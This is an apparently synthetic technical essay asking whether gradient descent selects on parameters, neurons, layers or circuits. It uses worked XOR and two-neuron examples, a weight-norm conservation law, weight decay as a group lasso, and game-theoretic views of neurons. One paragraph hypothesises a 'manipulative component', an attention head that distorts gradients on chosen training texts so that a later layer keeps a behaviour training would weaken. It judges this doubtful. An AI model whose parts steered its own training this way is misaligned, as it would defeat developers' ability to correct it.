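# Which parts of a neural network gradient descent selects or removes: parameters, neurons, layers or circuits

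## Networks, gradients and what counts as a unit of selection

Gradient descent is the procedure that trains nearly all modern neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Gradient descent changes these in many small steps, most of which slightly reduce the network's errors on example data. During training, some parts of the network come to matter a great deal to its output and others hardly at all. Researchers often describe this as selection, a term from evolutionary biology, but they disagree about what it acts on. The candidates are the single parameter, the neuron, the layer and the circuit, which is a portion of the network that carries out an identifiable computation. The answer bears on whether training removes a part that feeds bad information to the rest.

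### A small network and a transformer

Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Neural Networks*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, define a neuron as a weighted sum followed by a simple non-linear function:

z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b,  a = f(z)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights of the connections, b is a constant called the bias, and f is the activation function. A very common choice for f is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a feedforward network, the neurons are arranged in layers. The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next, and no connections run backwards. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. In what follows, "neuron" means one hidden unit together with its incoming weights, its activation function and its outgoing weights.

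The textbook's example is a network for XOR, the function that equals 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single neuron of the simplest kind cannot compute it. Two hidden neurons are enough:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),  y = h₁ − 2h₂

The textbook also applies a ReLU to y, which doesn't change any of the four answers. The first neuron, h₁, counts how many inputs are on. The second outputs 1 only when both are on, and its outgoing weight of −2 cancels the 2 from h₁. Jurafsky and Martin set these weights by hand, but in a real network they are learned through training.

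Large language models use a bigger design, the transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of blocks, anywhere from 12 to 96 or more according to Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*. Each block contains an attention layer and a small feedforward network. The attention layer consists of several attention heads, and each head moves information between positions in the text. For the token at position i, a head computes

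headᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

where j runs over that token and all earlier ones, vⱼ is information from token j, and the weights αᵢⱼ, which add up to 1, depend on how well the two tokens match. The original transformer had embeddings of 512 numbers, eight heads to a layer and 2,048 hidden neurons in each feedforward network.

Each head and feedforward layer adds its output to a running total for the token, called the residual stream, instead of passing it directly to the next layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers, and shows that the heads within a layer work independently of one another. A researcher can therefore remove one head's contribution from the sum and measure the difference. Any part whose contribution can be measured separately in this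 way counts as a component. Information stays in the stream until a later component cancels it. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some heads and neurons do this by adding the negative of what an earlier component wrote, and h₂ plays a similar role in the XOR network.

### How training changes the parameters

Training needs a number that measures how wrong the network is. This is the loss, the average penalty over N examples:

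L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(ŷᵢ, yᵢ)

where θ stands for all the parameters, ŷᵢ is the network's answer to example i and yᵢ is the correct one. For XOR the penalty can be the squared error. For a language model it is large when the network gave a low probability to the token that actually came next.

The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each parameter changes:

∇L = (∂L/∂θ₁, …, ∂L/∂θₙ)

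Backpropagation is the method for computing that list. It works backwards from the output and multiplies rates of change along the way. For a weight w that carries input x into a hidden neuron with outgoing weight v, one example contributes

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂y) · v · f′(z) · x

If any factor is zero on every example, the loss gradient does not change that weight. This happens in a dead ReLU neuron, which outputs zero on all the inputs tested, because the slope f′(z) is zero on each of them.

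Stochastic gradient descent then moves every parameter a short way against its gradient, which it estimates from a small random batch of examples B:

θ ← θ − η ∇L_B(θ)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Theorists often study gradient flow instead, the limit in which the steps become infinitely small. Many training runs also use weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero by a fixed proportion at each step:

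θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η ∇L_B(θ)

In plain gradient descent, weight decay is the same as adding a penalty on squared weights to the loss. A weight that does nothing to lower the loss therefore shrinks toward zero.

### Two senses of selection

In the strict sense, selection means that variants compete and some are discarded. Biologists usually state its conditions as Richard Lewontin did in 1970 (quoted in Arthur 2026, *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*): individuals in a population differ, the differences affect survival and reproduction, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. An engineer who trains twenty copies of a network, keeps the best few and makes altered copies of those is using selection in this sense. An ordinary training run instead has a single network, and each step overwrites it.

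In the loose sense, selection means that some parts of a network gain influence on the output while others lose it. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) uses the word this way, treating the random starting weights as the initial variation and gradient descent as the force that amplifies patterns which reduce error and diminishes the rest. *What are Neural Networks made of?* (2019) gives a more exact mechanism. A gradient step increases the weight on a feature that correlates with the right answer but has too little weight, and strengthens the parameters along the path to that feature.

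The two senses of "selection" are closer than they seem. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam et al., 2020) analyses a procedure that randomly changes one network's parameters and accepts or rejects each change according to its effect on the loss. This procedure discards rejected variants, yet for very small changes it is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise. Researchers still dispute whether gradient descent is itself selection, although *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) proves that stochastic gradient descent becomes a faithful simulation of Darwinian evolution once it includes a particular kind of noise. From here on, "selection" has the loose sense unless preceded by "strict".

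### Three tests for a unit

Biologists have long argued over whether selection acts on genes, organisms or groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) cites an early definition of a unit as something that "responds to selective forces as a unit". It also explains that genes that tend to be inherited together do not behave as separate units, even if they look separate on the chromosome.

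For networks, the unit of selection is the smallest part that training strengthens or weakens as a whole. A part has a good claim to the title if it meets three tests:

- its parameters rise and fall together during training;
- an observer can predict its fate from its own properties;
- its removal has a distinct effect, one that the removal of its pieces does not already account for.

Research on how networks work uses a similar removal test. In the course slides *NLP1 Intro to Interpretability 2025* (2025), a component is important if changing or removing it changes the model's behaviour. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, measured this by deleting neurons from image classifiers, singly and in groups. Neurons that were active only for one kind of image, such as cats, were no more important than neurons with no discernible pattern, so the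 fact that a neuron seems to have a clear role is poor evidence that it is important in this sense.

The XOR network is small enough to work through by hand. The table gives its output y with both neurons in place and with one or both removed.

| Inputs x₁, x₂ | Correct answer | Both neurons | Without h₁ | Without h₂ | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
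| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | | 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The parameters of h₂ tend to move together. The gradient on its incoming weights contains its outgoing weight as a factor, and the gradient on its outgoing weight contains its output, so when one side shrinks, the gradient on the other weakens. h₂ also passes the removal test, since the network gets exactly one answer wrong without it. But it fails on prediction, because what training does to h₂ depends on h₁ and can't be foreseen by inspecting h₂ alone. If training adjusts only the outgoing weight of h₂ and everything else stays fixed, the loss is lowest at a weight of −2 when h₁ is present. When h₁ is absent, the loss is lowest at 0, so the same h₂ stops contributing to the output.

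The pair does better. For any given outgoing weight of h₁, the best outgoing weight for h₂ is −2 times that value, so the two tend to grow or shrink in proportion. The pair's weights also determine the error on all four inputs, and therefore every gradient step, but this is easy to satisfy in a network that contains nothing else. In a large network, other components would make the steps harder to predict from the pair alone. In the removal test, taking out either neuron alone does more damage (1.5 and 1.0) than taking out both (0.5), so the joint effect is not the sum of the separate effects.

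Transformers contain pairs like this. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes two attention heads in different layers that together continue a repeated pattern. One head copies information about each token to the token after it. The other, the induction head, needs that information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token, and then raises the probability of the token that followed that occurrence.

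### Fading, pruning and ablation

A component can lose its influence in three ways that are easy to confuse. One is fading, which happens during training without anyone choosing it. For example, if the XOR network has a third hidden neuron, h₃ = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), with an outgoing weight of 0.5, that neuron is active only when both inputs are 0, and it changes the output there from the correct 0 to 0.5. The other two neurons output zero on that input, so it produces a gradient only for h₃, with values of 0.25 for the outgoing weight and 0.125 for the bias. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step lowers the outgoing weight from 0.5 to 0.475. Further steps take it toward zero, until h₃ still produces an output but no longer affects y.

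In pruning, an engineer permanently deletes weights or components, usually after training and often so that the network takes less compute to run. The faded h₃ would be an obvious candidate. But an engineer can also prune a neuron that training was strengthening up to the last step, so we can't tell from a list of pruned neurons which ones faded during training.

In an ablation, a researcher switches off a component's output or replaces it with another value, leaving the weights unchanged, and compares the network's behaviour before and after. The last three columns of the table are ablations. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 of them on attention heads in a study of 34 transformers. In small models, ablating the induction heads greatly reduced how much earlier text helped the network predict later text. Such a result shows that the finished network depends on the component, but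 not how training built that dependence. Ablation has limits even as a measure of importance.

### Faulty signals and manipulative components

A faulty signal is a component's output that, taken alone, makes the network's answer worse. The output of h₃ is faulty, at least until training shrinks its weight. The output of h₂ is also faulty by this definition, because adding h₂ with h₁ switched off raises the error from 0.5 to 1.5, even though the full network needs h₂ to compute XOR.

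A manipulative component, so far hypothetical, is one whose output steers how training changes other parts of the network while raising the training loss. Suppose that an attention head adds a small error only on the training texts that would otherwise lead gradient descent to weaken a certain behaviour in a later layer, and that this error reverses the gradient there. The loss on those texts rises slightly, and the later layer keeps the behaviour. The gradient corrects h₃'s wrong answer at its source, whereas the imagined head's error matters mainly because it changes the gradient elsewhere. It is doubtful that such a head could last, because its output raises the loss and the gradient therefore tends to change the head's own weights to reduce the error.

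## The view that training acts on single parameters

The formula for gradient descent does not group parameters into neurons. It changes each parameter according to that parameter's own effect on the loss, which all the parameters share. Once backpropagation has computed the gradient, an engineer could update each parameter separately, in any order, and get the same network. On this view, the parameter is the unit of selection, and "neuron" and "circuit" are convenient labels for groups of parameters.

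Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2019), in *Experimental study of the neuron-level mechanisms emerging from backpropagation*, write that gradient descent treats the network as "an unstructured collection of parameters" and ignores its division into neurons. They contrast it with learning rules built around the neuron, such as Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends are active together.

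The mathematics of small steps lends the view more support. When every parameter moves slightly against its gradient, the loss changes by approximately

ΔL ≈ −η [(∂L/∂θ₁)² + … + (∂L/∂θₙ)²]

Every parameter has its own term in this sum, and no term can raise the loss. Under gradient flow, the corresponding formula for the rate of change is exact at every instant, so the credit for an improvement can be divided exactly among single parameters. A component's errors also produce gradients on its own weights, and one argument against the survival of manipulative components relies on this fact.

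### Two neurons and one error

A very small network shows what the rule does to a faulty signal. Two hidden neurons each receive the input 1 and have no activation function. Each multiplies the input by an incoming weight w and then an outgoing weight v, so the output is

y = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂

The correct answer is 1 and the loss is L = ½(y − 1)². At the start the first neuron contributes 0.8, which helps. The second contributes −0.6, which is faulty, because on its own it takes the output further from 1 than silence would. The gradients are

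∂L/∂wᵢ = (y − 1)vᵢ,  ∂L/∂vᵢ = (y − 1)wᵢ

The table shows how the network changes in one step with a learning rate of 0.1. It also gives the point where gradient flow converges.

| | Start | Gradient at start | After one step | End of gradient flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1 | −0.64 | 1.064 | 1.231 |
| v₁ | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.88 | 1.075 |
| w₂ | 1 | 0.48 | 0.952 | 0.881 |
| v₂ | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.52 | −0.368 |
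| Helpful contribution, w₁v₁ | 0.8 | | 0.936 | 1.324 |
| Faulty contribution, w₂v₂ | −0.6 | | −0.495 | −0.324 |
| Output y | 0.2 | | 0.441 | 1 |
| Loss | 0.32 | | 0.156 | 0 |

The first step moves both w₂ and v₂ toward zero, which weakens the fault. It also strengthens the helpful neuron, though that neuron didn't cause the error. The output is too low, so reducing the bad contribution and increasing the good one both lower the loss. The two outgoing weights receive the same push of 0.08.

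All four gradients contain the factor y − 1, so training stops as soon as the output is right. To find where that happens under gradient flow, note that w² and v² change at the same rate within each neuron. The difference w² − v² therefore stays at 0.36 for the helpful neuron and 0.64 for the faulty one. Along that path the contributions add up to 1 when they reach about 1.324 and −0.324. The loss is zero, and a little over half of the original fault is still there. (Weight decay changes this outcome, because it keeps acting on the weights after the error has gone.)

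The second neuron's remaining contribution is still faulty by the definition above, because with the helpful neuron switched off, the network outputs −0.324, which is worse than 0. But the network now depends on that contribution, so removing the second neuron at the end of training would leave an output of 1.324 and raise the loss from 0 to about 0.052.

The second neuron's fault persists only because of the helpful neuron. If the helpful neuron were missing from the start, gradient flow would raise v₂ past zero, and the second neuron would end with a contribution of +1 and no fault.

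### How independent the updates really are

Supporters of the parameter view often say that gradient descent optimises every parameter independently. We can check this claim against the first step of the example, where the squared gradients add up to 1.92. The small-step formula predicts that the loss will fall by 0.1 × 1.92 = 0.192, but it actually falls by 0.164.

Part of the shortfall would occur even without interaction between the parameters. Moving one parameter while the other three stay fixed reduces the loss by 0.040 for w₁, 0.061 for v₁, 0.023 for w₂ and 0.061 for v₂. These add up to 0.184, slightly below 0.192 because the loss curve flattens as the error shrinks. The other 0.020 of the shortfall arises only when all four move together, because each update is sized to correct the whole error of 0.8 while the other three are also shrinking it.

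The combined effects of weight changes are harder to predict in deeper networks. *Batch Normalization* (2021) describes a chain with one neuron per layer and no activation function, so the output is the input times the product of all the weights. A learning rate chosen to lower the output by 0.1 may change it by a different amount, because weights changing together in pairs, in threes and so on, up to the number of layers, also affect the output. This makes the right learning rate very hard to choose. For example, if the input and all ten weights in a chain equal 1, adding up the effects of changing each weight alone predicts that lowering every weight by 0.1 will lower the output by 1, but the output falls by only 0.65. Raising every weight by 0.1 raises the output by 1.59.

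The gradient gives the right update for each parameter on the assumption that the other layers stay fixed, but in practice all the layers change at once, according to the standard textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), quoted in Machine Learning Mastery's *A Gentle Introduction to Batch Normalization for Deep Neural Networks*. Smaller steps reduce this problem, and it vanishes in the limit of infinitely small steps, known as gradient flow.

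Another kind of dependence remains no matter how small the steps are. In the example, w₁ and w₂ both start at 1 and both receive the input 1, but the first step raises one and lowers the other because their outgoing weights have opposite signs. Even the direction in which w₂ moves can't be predicted without knowing about the surrounding network.

The single parameter is therefore a poor unit of selection. Nobody can predict its fate from its own properties, and removing it has no distinct effect. Setting w₂ to zero changes the output in exactly the same way as setting v₂ to zero, because either change removes the whole neuron's contribution to the output. The parameter view correctly describes the form of the update, but it doesn't follow that each parameter's fate is independent of the others.

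Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer found a regular pattern at the level of neurons rather than single parameters. They trained small networks, with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, to recognise handwritten digits. Every ten batches they recorded, for 30,000 images and a random selection of neurons, whether a higher output from the neuron would raise or lower the loss. For most images, the direction of this effect stayed the same throughout training. In effect, training steadily pushed each neuron to respond more strongly to about half of the images and less strongly to the rest, and its responses to the two groups did move apart.

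The separation was incomplete. ReLU neurons sorted the images that activated them much more accurately than those that did not, which is consistent with a ReLU passing back no gradient for inputs that leave it inactive. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer call their evidence preliminary, and it comes from one simple design.

Backpropagation helps explain the result. For any one example, the gradient on each of a neuron's incoming weights is that weight's input, x, multiplied by the neuron's error signal, which is the same for all of them. The gradients are therefore grouped by neuron, even though the update rule doesn't refer to neurons.

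### Neurons as players in a game

If training consists of many separate adjustments that affect one another, game theory is a natural way to describe it. A mathematical game has players, each with a set of choices and a payoff that depends on what all the players choose. In the work described here, the players are mostly neurons, and "choosing" refers to whatever rule sets their weights. A neuron controls only its incoming weights, so in the two-neuron example w₁ and w₂ belong to one hidden neuron each, and v₁ and v₂ belong to the output unit.

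*Deep Learning Games* (Schuurmans and Zinkevich, 2016) treats neurons as players in a game and gives them all the same payoff, the negative of the training loss. Auxiliary players supply linear approximations of the loss and the activation functions, which makes each neuron's payoff linear in its own weights. The main theorem concerns Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. If the weights can take any value, these equilibria correspond one to one to the points where the gradient is zero. The proof requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, although smooth functions can approximate ReLU arbitrarily closely.

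The theorem identifies the equilibria where training can stop, but many of them contain faults. The two-neuron example ends at an equilibrium with a faulty contribution of −0.324, and a network with contributions of 5 and −4 is also at equilibrium. Setting all four weights to zero gives another, because every gradient is then zero, even though the output is 0 and the loss is 0.5.

Schuurmans and Zinkevich also trained networks with regret matching, a method from game theory that favours choices which would have done better in the past. On handwritten digits, one network ended with 32%, 26% and 63% of the weights in its three weight matrices at exactly zero, and it made fewer test errors than networks trained by the standard methods they tried. They also capped the sum of the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights, which favours zeros under any learning rule, so the result doesn't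 show that treating neurons as players removes useless connections.

*Deep Online Convex Optimization with Gated Games* (Balduzzi, 2016) presents a second version of the game, which covers ReLU networks. It begins with networks that have no activation function and shows that, with squared error, training each neuron is an ordinary regression problem. The target is what the rest of the network leaves unexplained, divided by the neuron's influence on the output. In the two-neuron example, the helpful neuron contributes 0.8 and leaves 0.2 unexplained. The faulty neuron's influence is v₂ = −0.6, so its best incoming weight is 0.2 / −0.6, or about −0.33. That weight would make its contribution +0.2 and remove the remaining error. By the same calculation, the best incoming weight for the helpful neuron is 2.

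The best change to either neuron alone would bring the loss to zero. Making both changes at once would move the output from 0.2 to 1.8 and leave the loss at 0.32. Changes that are good for each neuron separately don't combine into a good change for the network unless the steps are small.

A ReLU neuron takes part in this game only on inputs that activate it, and it incurs no loss on the others. Balduzzi proves that such networks approach a point of zero gradient at a rate that depends on each neuron's regret, which is the gap between how it did and how it would have done with the best fixed weights in hindsight, counted only over the inputs that activated it. A permanently inactive neuron therefore has no regret, however long it stays in the network. Balduzzi acknowledges this loophole but considers it mild in practice, since ReLU networks perform well even though some of their neurons become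 inactive.

#### When a neuron's own objective agrees with the gradient

If each neuron is treated as a player in a game and all neurons share one loss, their separate gradient steps automatically agree with gradient descent on the whole network, because the derivative of the loss with respect to one neuron's weights is that neuron's portion of the full gradient. The same would be true if the players were single parameters, layers or arbitrary sets of weights, so a game with a shared loss can't show that the neuron is the natural unit. A game in which each neuron has a private objective is more informative.

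Balduzzi, Vanchinathan and Buhmann (2015), in *Kickback cuts Backprop's red-tape*, define a ReLU neuron's private loss as the neuron's output multiplied by a feedback number from outside the neuron. If that number is the error signal from backpropagation, gradient descent on the private loss changes the neuron's weights exactly as ordinary training does. In a network with a single output, the error signal is the error at the output times the neuron's total influence on the output, summed over every path between them.

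Kickback, a simplified method from Balduzzi and colleagues, replaces a neuron's total influence on the output with its influence on the next layer alone. This feedback must have the correct sign, or the neuron's updates will increase the error. In a network of ordinary ReLU neurons, it's enough that all the weights beyond the first hidden layer are positive. Balduzzi and colleagues state a looser condition, that each neuron's summed influence on the next layer is positive, but this is not sufficient. For example, a neuron might feed two active neurons with weights of 2 and −1, which feed the output with weights of 1 and 3. Its summed influence on the next layer is 2 − 1 = 1, but its total influence on the output is 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1. Kickback still matched backpropagation in their experiments on two robotics datasets, in networks with up to three hidden layers.

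*Seeking Next Layer Neurons' Attention for Error-Backpropagation-Like Training* (Soltani Moakhar, Azizmalayeri and colleagues, 2023) trains each hidden neuron to maximise the overall size of its outgoing weights, which the neurons in the next layer control. Only the last layer is trained to reduce the loss. The idea is that later neurons will strengthen their connections to a neuron that supplies useful information.

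The two-neuron example shows why this can work. At the start, the output unit raises each v by 0.08 times the matching w. Increasing w₁ therefore gives the helpful neuron, whose v₁ is positive, a larger outgoing weight. For the faulty neuron, any increase brings v₂ = −0.6 closer to zero, so reducing w₂ helps preserve the strength of its outgoing weight. Gradient descent also increases w₁ and reduces w₂.

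The sizes of the moves can differ, though. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues cap the distance that each neuron's incoming weights may move in one step. Equal caps would move w₁ and w₂ equally far, whereas gradient descent moves them by 0.064 and 0.048. Their algorithm, BackMAN, multiplies each neuron's signal by a scaling factor to keep the move within the cap, and it is identical to gradient descent only if every factor equals 1. The proof that neurons would behave this way also assumes that they optimize only one step ahead, that the steps are very small, and that one neuron barely affects the signals coming back from the next layer.

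With equal architectures, BackMAN reached 98.93% accuracy on handwritten digits, against 99.10% for backpropagation. On small photographs in ten classes, its best accuracy was 91.33%, against 92.8% for backpropagation. The gap was wider with a hundred classes, where BackMAN reached 63.00% and backpropagation 75.61%. Training each neuron on its own objective can therefore produce a useful network, but not quite the one that the shared loss would produce. The neuron's objective rewards influence, and a neuron can have a large outgoing weight even when its contribution mostly cancels that of another neuron.

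### Whether gradient descent is selection at all

All of this assumes that "selection" is a fair word for what training does. People disagreed about that in an online discussion under the post *Optimisation*. The post separates outcomes of prediction, such as a hacker planning a break-in, from outcomes of selection, such as bacteria developing resistance to antibiotics. It places gradient descent on Atari games in the second group.

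One reader objected that gradient descent, unlike the other examples, is not selection in the strict sense because it has no pool of candidates, accepts or rejects nothing, and involves no real competition. The reader added that the distinction may matter in practice, since training a language model with evolutionary methods has produced different behaviour from training with gradient descent.

Another reader replied that both processes search a huge space of designs locally, with almost no foresight. On this account, the candidates are all the small steps training could take next, and they compete on how much each would reduce the loss. A further comment proposed that training selects among circuits already present in the random starting weights. That would make the circuit the unit of selection, and this claim needs different evidence.

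The idea of competing steps accurately describes the result of gradient descent. Among all steps of the same length, the one directly against the gradient gives the largest predicted reduction in the loss. In the two-neuron example, the first step has a length of about 0.139 and a predicted reduction of 0.192. A step of the same length that changed only v₁ would give a predicted reduction of only 0.111. But backpropagation calculates the best direction without trying the others. Each possible step is also a change to the network as a whole, so even if steps do compete, it doesn't follow that parameters do.

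Whitelam and colleagues found an equivalence between tiny random changes and noisy gradient descent, which partly supports the second reader. But in ordinary training the noise comes from the choice of examples in each batch, and it can make changes to different parameters correlated. At the start of the two-neuron example, v₁ and v₂ have equal gradients whatever the target is, so a batch with misleading targets changes both by the same amount, whereas random mutation would change them independently.

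The choice between the two senses of selection matters in practice for faulty components. Strict selection between the original two-neuron network and a variant without the faulty neuron would remove the fault at once, because the variant initially outputs 0.8 and has a loss of 0.02, against 0.32 for the original. Gradient descent never makes this comparison. It shrinks the fault gradually while increasing the helpful neuron's contribution to compensate. Under gradient flow, deleting the faulty neuron would lower the loss only until the output reaches about 0.81. At that point the helpful neuron contributes 1.19, so the network without the faulty neuron would overshoot the target by as much as the full network falls short. After that, strict selection would also keep the faulty neuron.

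## The view that neurons are the units that survive or fade

The update rule does not group weights by neuron, but a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights depend on each other. When the weights on one side shrink, the gradient on the other side gets smaller, as in the XOR network. According to the neuron view, this dependence makes the neuron the smallest part that training strengthens or weakens as a whole.

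### A quantity that gradient flow conserves

For ReLU neurons the dependence takes an exact form. Let w be the neuron's incoming weights and v its outgoing weights, and treat the bias as one more incoming weight with a constant input of 1. The neuron's output is a = ReLU(w·x), and it adds a·v to the inputs of the next layer. Let e be the list of rates at which the loss changes as those next-layer inputs change. When the neuron is active, one example gives the gradients

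∂L/∂v = a e,  ∂L/∂w = (e·v) x

Now multiply each weight by its own gradient and add up the results on each side of the neuron:

v·∂L/∂v = a (e·v)

w·∂L/∂w = (e·v)(w·x) = a (e·v)

The two sums are equal. If the neuron is inactive, both are zero, so they match on every example and on average. Under gradient flow each weight changes at a rate of minus its gradient, so ‖w‖² and ‖v‖² both change at the average rate of −2a(e·v). (The norm ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.) The difference between them never changes:

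‖w‖² − ‖v‖² = constant

If a neuron's two norms differ at the start, plain gradient flow therefore can't shrink both to zero, because their difference would then be zero too. The neuron's contribution can still vanish if the smaller norm reaches zero. This happens to h₃, the superfluous neuron in the XOR network. Its outgoing weight falls from 0.5 to 0, but its two incoming weights stay at −1 and its bias only drops from 1 to about 0.87. The neuron therefore still responds to its input, and new training data could give it a nonzero outgoing weight again.

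The law also restricts how gradient flow can correct a fault in a neuron. If the neuron has only one outgoing weight, and that weight is larger in magnitude than the norm of the incoming weights, the outgoing weight can never change sign. Gradient flow can then reduce the fault only by shrinking the incoming weights or turning them toward other inputs.

Real training takes finite steps, which slowly shrink the difference. In the two-neuron example, each step multiplies each neuron's w² − v² by 1 − η²(y − 1)², so the first step reduces the helpful neuron's difference from 0.36 to about 0.358. The shrinking stops when the error reaches zero, but continues if random noise keeps the error from settling. The law also fails for optimisers such as AdamW, a common choice for language models, which rescale each parameter's gradient separately.

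### Weight decay as a penalty on whole neurons

Weight decay removes the obstacle more directly. With decay of strength λ on all of a neuron's weights, the difference ‖w‖² − ‖v‖² shrinks at a rate of 2λ times its current size. Decay also favours networks with few active neurons, for a reason that begins with a simple inequality. Since (|w| − |v|)² can't be negative,

(w² + v²)/2 ≥ |w·v|

and the two sides are equal only when |w| = |v|. The left side, multiplied by λ, is the penalty on a neuron with one incoming and one outgoing weight. The right side measures the strength of its contribution. A ReLU neuron computes the same thing if its incoming weights and bias double and its outgoing weights halve, so the cheapest version of any neuron is the balanced one, and it costs λ|w·v|.

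Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, extend this to neurons with many weights, leaving biases out of the penalty. In any network that minimises the loss plus weight decay, every ReLU neuron has ‖w‖ = ‖v‖. For a network with one hidden layer, the penalty then amounts to

λ (‖w₁‖‖v₁‖ + … + ‖w_K‖‖v_K‖)

where K is the number of neurons. This is a group lasso, a penalty that tends to set whole groups of weights to zero together. Here each group is a neuron.

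An ordinary squared penalty shrinks weights but rarely makes them exactly zero. In a linear model with a weight c, the penalty λc²/2 has a slope of λc, which approaches zero as c does. The penalty λ|c| has a slope of size λ however small c gets, so c stays at zero if moving it away from zero would reduce the loss at a rate below λ.

The two-neuron example, with decay of strength 0.1, shows how much this changes. Training comes to rest when the push from the error balances the decay on every weight:

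(1 − y)v = 0.1w,  (1 − y)w = 0.1v

A neuron satisfies both equations only if its weights are zero or if 1 − y equals 0.1 or −0.1. In the first of these cases w = v, so the neuron's contribution is positive. In the second w = −v, the contribution is negative and the output must be 1.1. Both neurons share the same output, and negative contributions can't add up to 1.1. The contributions therefore add up to 0.9, and none of them is negative. (Training could also rest with all four weights at zero, but the slightest push would move it away.)

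| | Start | End without decay | End with decay of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁, v₁ | 1, 0.8 | 1.231, 1.075 | 0.926, 0.926 |
| w₂, v₂ | 1, −0.6 | 0.881, −0.368 | 0.206, 0.206 |
| First contribution, w₁v₁ | 0.8 | 1.324 | 0.858 |
| Second contribution, w₂v₂ | −0.6 | −0.324 | 0.042 |
| Output y | 0.2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Loss without the penalty | 0.32 | 0 | 0.005 |

The faulty neuron survives. Its outgoing weight rises above zero after about 60 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, and the neuron ends up making a small useful contribution. The two neurons' final contributions are proportional to their starting values of (w + v)², which are 3.24 for the first and 0.16 for the second. Each neuron's share therefore depends on both neurons' starting weights.

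Both neurons can survive weight decay here, because they compute the same thing and every split of 0.9 into positive parts incurs the same penalty. Weight decay does rule out two neurons cancelling each other, since both would add to the penalty.

Some faulty neurons do useful work, though. In the XOR network, h₂ makes the answer worse on its own but corrects h₁ when both inputs are on. A different pair of neurons can compute XOR without any cancellation:

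y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Each of these neurons improves the answer on its own, so neither is faulty. With biases left out, the group-lasso penalty is about 2.83λ for this network and 4.24λ for the textbook one. Weight decay therefore favors this network, but gradient descent that starts near the textbook solution may not reach it. Parhi and Nowak's results have the same limitation, because they describe networks at the global minimum of loss plus penalty, and the problem is non-convex, so training can settle elsewhere. The results apply even less directly to AdamW, whose decay is not equivalent to a penalty on squared weights.

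### A race between neurons

The group lasso describes where training with weight decay would ideally end. In *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, Pinson (2026) studies which neurons get ahead during training, without relying on weight decay. The analysis covers binary classifiers with a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons, trained by gradient flow from small random weights.

The process begins with alignment, in which each neuron's incoming weights rotate toward a target direction. Only the inputs that activate a neuron affect how its weights change. If its incoming weights pick up more signal from class 1 than from class 2, its outgoing weights shift toward raising the score of class 1 and lowering that of class 2. Early in training, its target direction is then roughly the sum of the class 1 inputs that activate it minus the sum of the class 2 inputs that do. The signs are reversed for a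 neuron that picks up more signal from class 2. Neurons that start in similar directions activate on similar inputs, so they tend to share a target.

While a neuron points far from its target, it rotates quickly and hardly grows. Growth becomes significant as the angle closes, which Pinson calls unlocking. If δ is the remaining angle and s = ‖w‖‖v‖ is the neuron's strength, then before the loss drops

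s(t) ≈ s(0) · e^(k·cos(δ)·t)

where k depends on the learning rate, the size of the errors and the inputs that activate the neuron. The exponential turns small advantages into large ones. Suppose that two neurons start with equal strength and cos(δ) is 0.9 for one and 0.6 for the other. By the time k·t reaches 10, the better-aligned neuron is about 20 times as strong.

The strongest neurons in a group account for most of the reduction in error. As the error falls, so does k, and growth slows for the whole group. Neurons that aligned late then receive too little gradient to catch up.

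Pinson tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, by training a network with 250 hidden neurons to separate airplanes and cats from cars and birds. In the first experiment, which used 200 images and very small starting weights, a neuron's initial angle to its target largely predicted its final strength. The angle after 500 steps, before the loss fell, predicted which neurons would end up strongest "very well". Many neurons became near-copies of each other, and merging them reduced the number of neurons to 150 while raising the loss by only 0.1%.

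The prediction held less well under more ordinary conditions. With larger starting weights, Pinson could no longer merge neurons without affecting the loss, and the exponential growth was less clear. The growth was even less clear with 2,000 images. The starting direction was still informative in both cases.

This is the best evidence that a neuron can pass the prediction test. At the very start of training, the network gives every image roughly even odds, so the errors are all about the same size. The target direction then depends on the data and the neuron's own weights, and can be found without inspecting the other neurons. Once the loss falls, the errors depend on everything the network has learned and the targets can move, so a neuron that started badly may still catch up.

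Neurons that are weak early in training don't always fade. In an experiment with four clusters of inputs of different sizes, the neurons aligned at four different speeds and the loss fell in four separate drops. Deleting the weakest neurons after the first drop might have removed the ones that were about to learn the next cluster.

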